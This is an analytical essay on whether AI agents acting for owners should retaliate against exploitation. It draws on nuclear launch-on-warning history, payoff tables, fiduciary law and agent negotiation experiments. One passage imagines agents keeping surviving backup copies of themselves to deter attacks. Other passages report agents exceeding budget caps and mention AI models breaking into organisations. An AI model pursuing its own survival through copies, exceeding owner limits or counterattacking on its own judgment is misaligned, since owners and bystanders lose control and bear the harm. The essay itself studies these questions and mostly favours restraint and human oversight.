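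Supporters of launch on warning argued that it would deter an attack. Harold Brown, a former secretary of the air force, suggested in 1970 that it would make a Soviet strike on American missile fields risky, because the missiles might be launched before the Soviet warheads arrived. As secretary of defense later in the decade, he supported adding a version of it to the US nuclear war plan.

William Odom, a White House adviser, objected in 1979 that the warning systems weren't good enough. He also argued that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" because the Soviet missiles would already have launched. In the decision rule's terms, he thought d was very low, so the United States would run a large risk of error to prevent very little further damage.

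The Reagan administration took a middle position. Its policy was to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do, without relying irrevocably on launch on warning. This resembles graded refusal in a dispute where conflict would be very harmful.

The risk of error builds up over time. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year, and leaders have a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a real attack. Over 40 years, a policy of launch on warning would have about a 33% chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. An AI agent that handled one such alarm every day, with the same error rate, would reach the same risk in 40 days.

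### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, checked for visual confirmation and found none. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system might be unreliable. He reported a false alarm. An investigation later found that the system's software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

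Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He explains that the Soviet Union considered launch on warning around 1970 but rejected it in favour of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but only after the first nuclear explosions.

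If the leadership had believed the alarm, it could have issued a "preliminary command". This would have made a launch physically possible and let a reserve command post order one if it confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership. Because the preliminary command wasn't itself a launch order, Soviet leaders could respond to a warning without making an irreversible decision. Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, in case it was an accident.

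Other alarms had already reached the top of the command chain. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit was showing his system to a visiting party official and ran it in training mode without telling his superiors. The system sent every higher command centre a report of a missile attack from China. One centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the launch procedure.

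Podvig relies heavily on memoirs and interviews because few Soviet documents are available, and not everyone agrees with him. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. If Blair was right about 1983, Petrov's judgement mattered more than it did on Podvig's account. On either account, a policy of waiting for confirmation makes a false alarm less dangerous, because peace no longer depends on one officer being right within minutes.

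### Forces that survive an attack

The Soviet Union could wait to use its weapons because it expected some of them to survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of Soviet mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Commanders therefore had little reason to use their weapons early for fear of losing them.

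Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes for decades, recalled that toughening missiles to fly through nuclear explosions cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2019).

Forces that survive also make an attack less attractive in the first place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's ability to retaliate, D the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

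(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth at least 122. At 50%, the prize must be worth at least 1,020, and at 10%, at least 9,100. A defender can therefore get much of its protection from being hard to disarm, even if it responds slowly.

The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. It assumes that the first side to build an aligned system will dominate the other in every domain, so the loser will never be able to strike back and waiting is no longer safe. This assumption may be too strong, since a country a few months behind would probably still have its weapons and allies. But where it holds, lessons from nuclear deterrence could make an agent too patient.

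Some governments may now be moving toward faster responses. Podvig notes that Russia's official doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, although he thinks this may be partly intended to keep opponents guessing. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet system known as Dead Hand as an example of an automatic and largely irrevocable commitment to retaliate. Podvig, however, reports that Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. A government or company that gave an AI agent the job of retaliating automatically would be taking a step that the Soviet leadership rejected.

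### Defence and retaliation

An agent that postpones retaliation can still defend itself, for example by blocking commands, isolating a machine or restoring data from a backup. These measures limit damage without harming the other side, and the agent can often reverse them later by unblocking a server or reconnecting a machine.

Defence also weakens the case for retaliation. In the first example, the eastern agent should retaliate to prevent a possible loss of 1,000. If it can isolate the affected controllers and cut the possible loss to 100, retaliation saves only 30 on average, less than its cost of 50. Hugging Face's repairs after the July 2026 intrusion are a real example of such defence.

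The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the eastern agent cuts the shared power line to protect its substation, it may also black out a western city. It should isolate only the one controller if that is enough, and tell its neighbour how to restore the connection. Defence can even kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

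Defence can also look like preparation for an attack, as in Jervis's spiral model. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports that some analysts see China's nuclear build-up as partly a response to American missile defences. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have less to fear from retaliation, so its rival may worry that it will strike first. Hardened silos are less threatening than missile defences because they protect a country's ability to retaliate without weakening anyone else's. For AI agents, offline backups and spare controllers should likewise be less threatening than a tool for disabling a neighbour's servers, which would alarm the neighbour even if its owner meant it only for emergencies.

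### When the weaker side can't wait

The most serious objection to this argument for patience is that waiting is safe only for an agent that can survive the first attack. A weaker agent may lose everything if it waits, including its ability to respond, so advice to stay calm and gather evidence favours stronger agents.

China's nuclear forces seem to support this objection. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a Pentagon estimate that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024, compared with about 3,700 for the United States. The Pentagon also believes China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos to support early warning counterstrike, a posture similar to launch on warning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting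 this posture, which would make its forces more likely to survive an attack. She adds that it isn't clear how much confirmation China would require before launching.

But weakness can't be the whole explanation. American estimates put China's arsenal at only about 200 warheads in 2020, and Cheng describes China's growing interest in early warning counterstrike as a change. China is moving toward a faster response as it gets stronger. A quick response requires satellites, radars and missiles kept ready to launch, which the weakest countries can't afford.

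A weaker side can deter an attack even if it would lose most of its forces, as long as enough would survive to make the attack not worth it. Suppose an agent keeps backup copies of itself, and each has a 15% chance of surviving an attack. With ten copies, there is an 80% chance that at least one survives, and with 20 copies, a 96% chance. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but an attacker that finds a flaw in one may be able to destroy them all. A surviving copy also needs a way to respond, such as control of a switch or an ally that has promised to act on its evidence.

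An agent that has none of these faces a much harder choice between waiting, which may leave it unable to respond, and striking early, which may start a war over a false alarm. The stronger side has a selfish reason to help it avoid that choice, because a neighbour that fears losing everything is more likely to attack by mistake. The western grid operator, for example, could agree to leave its neighbour's backup controllers alone and let outside inspectors check that it does.

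## Who bears the losses from exploitation

When an AI agent accepts exploitation without retaliating, its principal bears the loss. A cycle of escalating retaliation harms more people, including both agents' principals and people with no part in the dispute, such as patients in a hospital that loses power. An agent that prevents this cycle by holding back therefore benefits all of these people, although only its own principal bears the loss from the exploitation.

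### Why owners choose agents that are too tough

An invented example shows how this affects an owner's choice of agent. Suppose an agent sees 100 apparent wrongs a year, and each time it retaliates there is a 5% chance of a spiral. In a spiral, each of the two owners loses 10 units and third parties lose 30. The more often the agent retaliates, the less its owner loses to exploitation.

| Share of wrongs the agent answers | Owner's loss to exploitation | Spirals the agent starts | Owner's loss from exploitation and these spirals | Loss per owner if all owners do the same | The same, with third parties |
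|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 75 |
| 30% | 28 | 1.5 | 43 | 58 | 103 |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 70 | 160 |

An owner that chooses alone will pick 60%, because it can't affect how many spirals other owners' agents start. If every owner does this, each loses 70. They would each lose less if they all agreed on 30%, but that choice leaves out third parties' losses. When those losses are counted too, 10% is the best of the three policies. No owner has a selfish reason to switch to 10% first, since it would lose 85 if the others stayed at 60%.

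These totals leave out exploiters' gains, which would favour restraint even more. They also leave out deterrence, including the protection firm agents can give everyone else. If all the figures are proportional to the number of apparent wrongs, the 60% policy would have to prevent more than 53% of those wrongs to do better than the 10% policy.

### The argument from acting for others

Suppose that restraint really is better for everyone taken together. An owner could still object that its agent has no right to be generous with the owner's money. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

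1. A person may choose to accept a wrong done to themselves.
2. An AI agent acts for a principal, who bears the loss when the agent accepts a wrong.
3. Nobody may accept a wrong on someone else's behalf without that person's consent.
4. So an AI agent may not accept exploitation on its principal's behalf without the principal's consent.

Augustine drew a similar line in a letter to Publicola from around 398. He disapproved of killing to save one's own life, but made an exception for soldiers and officials who act in defence of others. Tolstoy, a pacifist, rejected such exceptions. In an 1896 letter to the American reformer Ernest Crosby, he considered a man who sees a robber about to kill a child. Tolstoy argued that the man can't know whether the robber would have killed the child, but if he kills the robber, that death is certain.

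An AI agent with good evidence can partly answer Tolstoy, because it can estimate how likely the harm is. But most people who accept using force to defend others allow only as much as the defence requires. That limit would allow the eastern agent to block the strange commands, but rarely to counterattack after they had stopped.

The law has a version of the third premise. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, owes a principal legal duties of loyalty and care. In the United States, a lawyer who thinks an unfair settlement is worth accepting must still leave the decision to the client. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) work out what these duties would mean for AI systems whose operators are fiduciaries, although they stress that the law here is unsettled. An agent that gives away its owner's money to stay on good terms with a neighbour looks disloyal,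 because loyalty means putting the principal's interests first. Care means being well informed before deciding, so an agent that retaliates before checking its logs looks careless.

An agent that doesn't retaliate hasn't necessarily accepted the wrong, because it can record what happened and leave its owner free to demand payment later. Restraint is also often in the owner's own interest, because the owner could lose far more in a spiral of retaliation than from the exploitation. The objection therefore applies only to the part of the loss that the owner bears for other people's benefit. In the table, an owner that moves from 60% to 10% loses 15 more units a year, and it could fairly complain about that additional loss.

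### Consent in advance

An owner could consent before any dispute arises, by choosing a forgiving agent or by signing terms that describe the agent's policy. Benthall and Shekman argue that consent alone doesn't satisfy a fiduciary's duty. Most people don't read the contracts they sign online, and a system's design can steer them toward agreeing. Instructions are also never complete. An owner that told its agent to avoid needless disputes probably wasn't thinking about the permanent loss of a power line.

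The law has two ways of filling such gaps. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the principal's directions, while under the best-interests model, which Benthall and Shekman prefer for AI, it uses its own discretion to serve the principal. An obedient agent ordered never to back down would fight over a misaddressed maintenance scan, whereas a best-interests agent would ask the neighbour first. The drawback of the best-interests model is that the agent and the developer that trained it decide which losses are worth accepting.

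That developer may have its own interest in making its agents forgiving. If thousands of copies of its model deal with one another, public feuds between them would damage its business. The owners would then bear losses to protect the developer's reputation. A fiduciary normally has to disclose a conflict of interest like this, so a developer that trains its agents to forgive should at least say so to the people who will bear the losses.

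Benthall and Shekman also describe an economic justification for fiduciary duties, which is that the duties supply the terms both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail. This suggests asking what an owner would have agreed to. In the example, an owner would accept the 30% policy if it bound all the others too, because its loss would fall from 70 to 58, but not if it had to adopt the policy alone, because its loss would rise to 73. This hypothetical consent therefore supports a shared rule of restraint much better than it supports one agent's decision to show restraint alone.

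The principal may itself be acting for others. The board of the eastern grid company could agree to give up capacity without its customers having agreed to blackouts. Fiduciary law imposes a duty of impartiality on a fiduciary who serves several people with conflicting interests. Benthall and Shekman explain that this duty allows unequal treatment, as long as self-interest and favouritism play no part in how the fiduciary balances those interests. A board could therefore let some customers lose more than others, but not to protect its own bonuses.

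### Bystanders and the limits of loyalty

An owner can waive its own claims, but not those of patients in a western hospital. These patients are not beneficiaries of the eastern agent, so its duties of loyalty and impartiality don't cover them. Their protection comes from laws and moral duties that also bind the owner. An agent can't gain a right to harm outsiders by working for an owner who has no such right, just as company directors must still obey the law when they serve their shareholders.

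This resolves many of the hardest cases. If the eastern agent could keep its share of the line only by blacking out a western city, and it refuses, its owner loses capacity but nothing it was entitled to. The owner has no more grounds for complaint than a client whose lawyer refuses to bribe a witness.

The remaining disputes are those in which retaliation would be lawful, harm no outsiders and leave the principal better off. For example, a purchasing agent might discover that a supplier has overcharged it and be able to withhold the next order at little cost. If it keeps buying to preserve goodwill in the wider market, the objection holds, and the agent needs its principal's permission.

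### Losses when one side has a weaker agent

A principal can also lose a lot because its agent bargains badly, even if no one clearly does anything wrong. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Nine models played both roles against each other and against themselves, at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds per deal.

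Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer got prices 9.5% lower on average than a strong seller did, and 14% lower in the worst case. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones.

Those percentages are shares of the price, so profit can fall by a much larger percentage. If an item costs the seller 80 and a strong agent would sell it for 100, a 9.5% price cut reduces the profit from 20 to 10.5. The average price in the comparison was over $1.4 million, so homes probably account for most of the result. The models are also old, so the gap may be different today.

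In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each of them got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

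For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are roughly 13% and 12%. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The owners hardly noticed their losses. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This is a problem for any defence of restraint that relies on consent, because owners who can't see a loss won't object to it or change their instructions.

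Telling an agent to be aggressive didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less. An owner that wants a tougher agent may therefore need a better model rather than sterner instructions, although this evidence comes from a low-stakes market in which 69 colleagues spent money they had been given.

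Neither experiment measured forgiveness or retaliation, but both suggest that if restraint invites more exploitation, people with cheaper agents would bear more than their share of the losses. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use small models on their own devices to deal with merchants who use large models in the cloud. Small losses on each deal add up, and a rule requiring every agent to be equally forgiving would cost these shoppers more than the merchants.

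### What developers' rules require

Developers' written rules influence how an agent treats these losses before an owner gives it any instructions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests, including when another AI agent represents that side. Claude should be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, and it may treat an agent with suspicion if the agent is clearly adversarial or means harm.

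The passage makes Claude's courtesy conditional on the other agent's courtesy, but it doesn't address retaliation or limit how much Claude may let its principal lose to keep the peace. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They make an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model, and repeated bargaining seems to be such a case.

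OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, including intentions that the instructions don't spell out. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should also help users pursue their own goals, though OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

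Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the main changes, including clearer guidance on when a model needs authorisation for side effects and explicit support for human oversight and correction. It lists no rule about retaliating against another agent.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that controlling side effects used to be a root-level principle, which users couldn't override, and is now a user-level one, which they can. Users are the wrong people to relax this limit, because they gain from a tougher agent while outsiders bear much of the damage from a spiralling conflict. The change may matter little in practice, since minimising harm is another of the five values and OpenAI kept its absolute prohibitions. But an owner that wants to know how much its agent would sacrifice to avoid a conflict will have to set that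 limit itself.

### Caps set by the principal

Owners can share or limit the losses in several ways. The next table compares some of them for a single act of exploitation that takes 12 units from the victim's owner, gives the exploiter 10 and wastes the other 2. The figures are averages, and the cap applies to a whole year.

| Arrangement | Victim's owner loses | Other people lose | Exploiter gains |
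|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Cap of 60 a year | 12, up to five times | 0 | 10, up to five times |
| Insurance that repays 75% | 3, plus a premium | 9 | 10 |
| Compensation, exploiter always found | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Compensation, exploiter found half the time | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Court, exploiter always found, costs of 5 each | 5 | 0 | −7 |

A cap on losses leaves the owner bearing the whole loss but limits it to an amount the owner has chosen. Setting a cap is also a clearer form of consent than a general instruction to be forgiving. Others can still profit from exploiting the agent until its losses reach the cap. The cap does not protect third parties, who may suffer most when the agent stops tolerating exploitation.

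Language models don't always stay within such limits. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyers' agents accepted prices above their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. Some revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and the seller then raised its price above the listed one. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. An owner would be safer enforcing the cap outside the model, for example through a bank account that refuses further payments, and not telling the agent how much it could afford to lose.

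### Insurance and common funds

Insurance spreads the loss over everyone who pays premiums, but the exploiter still keeps its 10 units. Exploitation may also become more common, because an insured owner has less reason to choose a careful agent. A good insurer can offset this by charging more to cover agents that are easy to exploit. Because it sees claims from many owners, it may also notice that one opponent is cheating all of them.

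Fraud is a serious risk. If a fund repaid losses in full, two owners could stage an exploitation in which one loses 12 and is repaid while the other keeps 10, and they could repeat this until someone checked. The fund might also be unable to pay its claims if many insured agents run on the same model, because an exploiter that finds a weakness in that model could cause thousands of claims in a week.

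Unlike ordinary insurance, a common fund could pay owners for being restrained. When an owner in the first example moves from 60% to 10%, it loses 15 more units a year, but other owners and third parties lose 100 fewer. They could pay it 15 and still be 85 better off. The money would probably have to come from a tax or levy on everyone who deploys agents, because hospital patients can't negotiate with grid operators. The fund would also need to audit how often each agent retaliates. Its worst flaw is that exploiters would take more from the restrained owners, so part of the money would in effect reward exploitation.

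### Compensation by the wrongdoer

Compensation is the only arrangement so far that makes exploitation unprofitable, and it does so without a counterattack. However, it depends on finding the exploiter. With these payoffs, damages of 12 units deter exploitation only if the exploiter expects to pay them more than 83% of the time. Larger damages can make up for a lower chance of payment. If victims identify half of all exploiters, doubling the damages to 24 units restores the deterrent and covers the victims' average loss.

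In practice, the victim may not know anything happened, as with two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026. The exploiter may be bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, and money can't repair an irreversible loss. Large damages are also hard on an owner whose agent made an honest mistake, or whose idea of fairness differed from the victim's.

Even after investigators trace the agent, several parties may be at fault. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, discusses an agent that mistakenly makes a costly purchase. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for each action, and the user could have refused to let it buy things at all. If each expects the other to pay, neither will take much care. A simple rule is to charge the loss to whoever could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost. In most cases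 that will be the company, since one approval step would protect all of its users.

Owners could also be liable for the harm their agents' retaliation does to others. In the first example, each spiral costs the other owner and third parties 40 units. If the owner whose agent started the spiral had to pay for that harm, its total loss would be 75 at the 10% policy and 160 at the 60% policy, so it would choose restraint out of self-interest. But both sides in a spiral usually claim that the other started it. The rule would also make some real victims pay for defending themselves, unless courts excused a proportionate response.

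### Referral to humans and courts

An agent can pass the dispute to a person. The owner then bears the staff time and delay, and the exploiter faces an opponent that is slower but harder to predict. This solves the problem of consent, at least when the person is the principal or has the principal's authority. The dispute may still escalate, because an angry manager may be quicker to retaliate than the agent.

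Referring every dispute would burden the owner too much. If the owner lost 1 unit on each referral in the first example, they would lose twice as much from 100 referrals as from exploitation under the most forgiving policy. An agent should refer only large or irreversible decisions, but an exploiter can then keep each wrong just below the threshold. Referral also fails when the other side acts in seconds.

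Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified person be able to monitor and stop any equipment run by Claude that could injure someone. The equipment must also go into a safe state if the AI is disconnected. Such a person could prevent a grid agent from launching a dangerous counterattack if they had time to understand what was happening, but the power to stop the agent wouldn't help much if it had been too generous.

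Courts can decide the punishment instead of the agents. They can hear from third parties, order payment in proportion to the loss, and declare the matter closed, which an agent in a feud can't do by itself. Taxpayers bear part of the cost, and small claims may not be worth bringing. If each side has to pay its own fees of 5, a victim has no reason to sue over a loss of 3, even if it is certain to win. A court that could handle thousands of small claims between agents cheaply would solve much of this problem, but Anthropic concluded from its office market that the legal framework for agents that trade on people's behalf doesn't exist yet.
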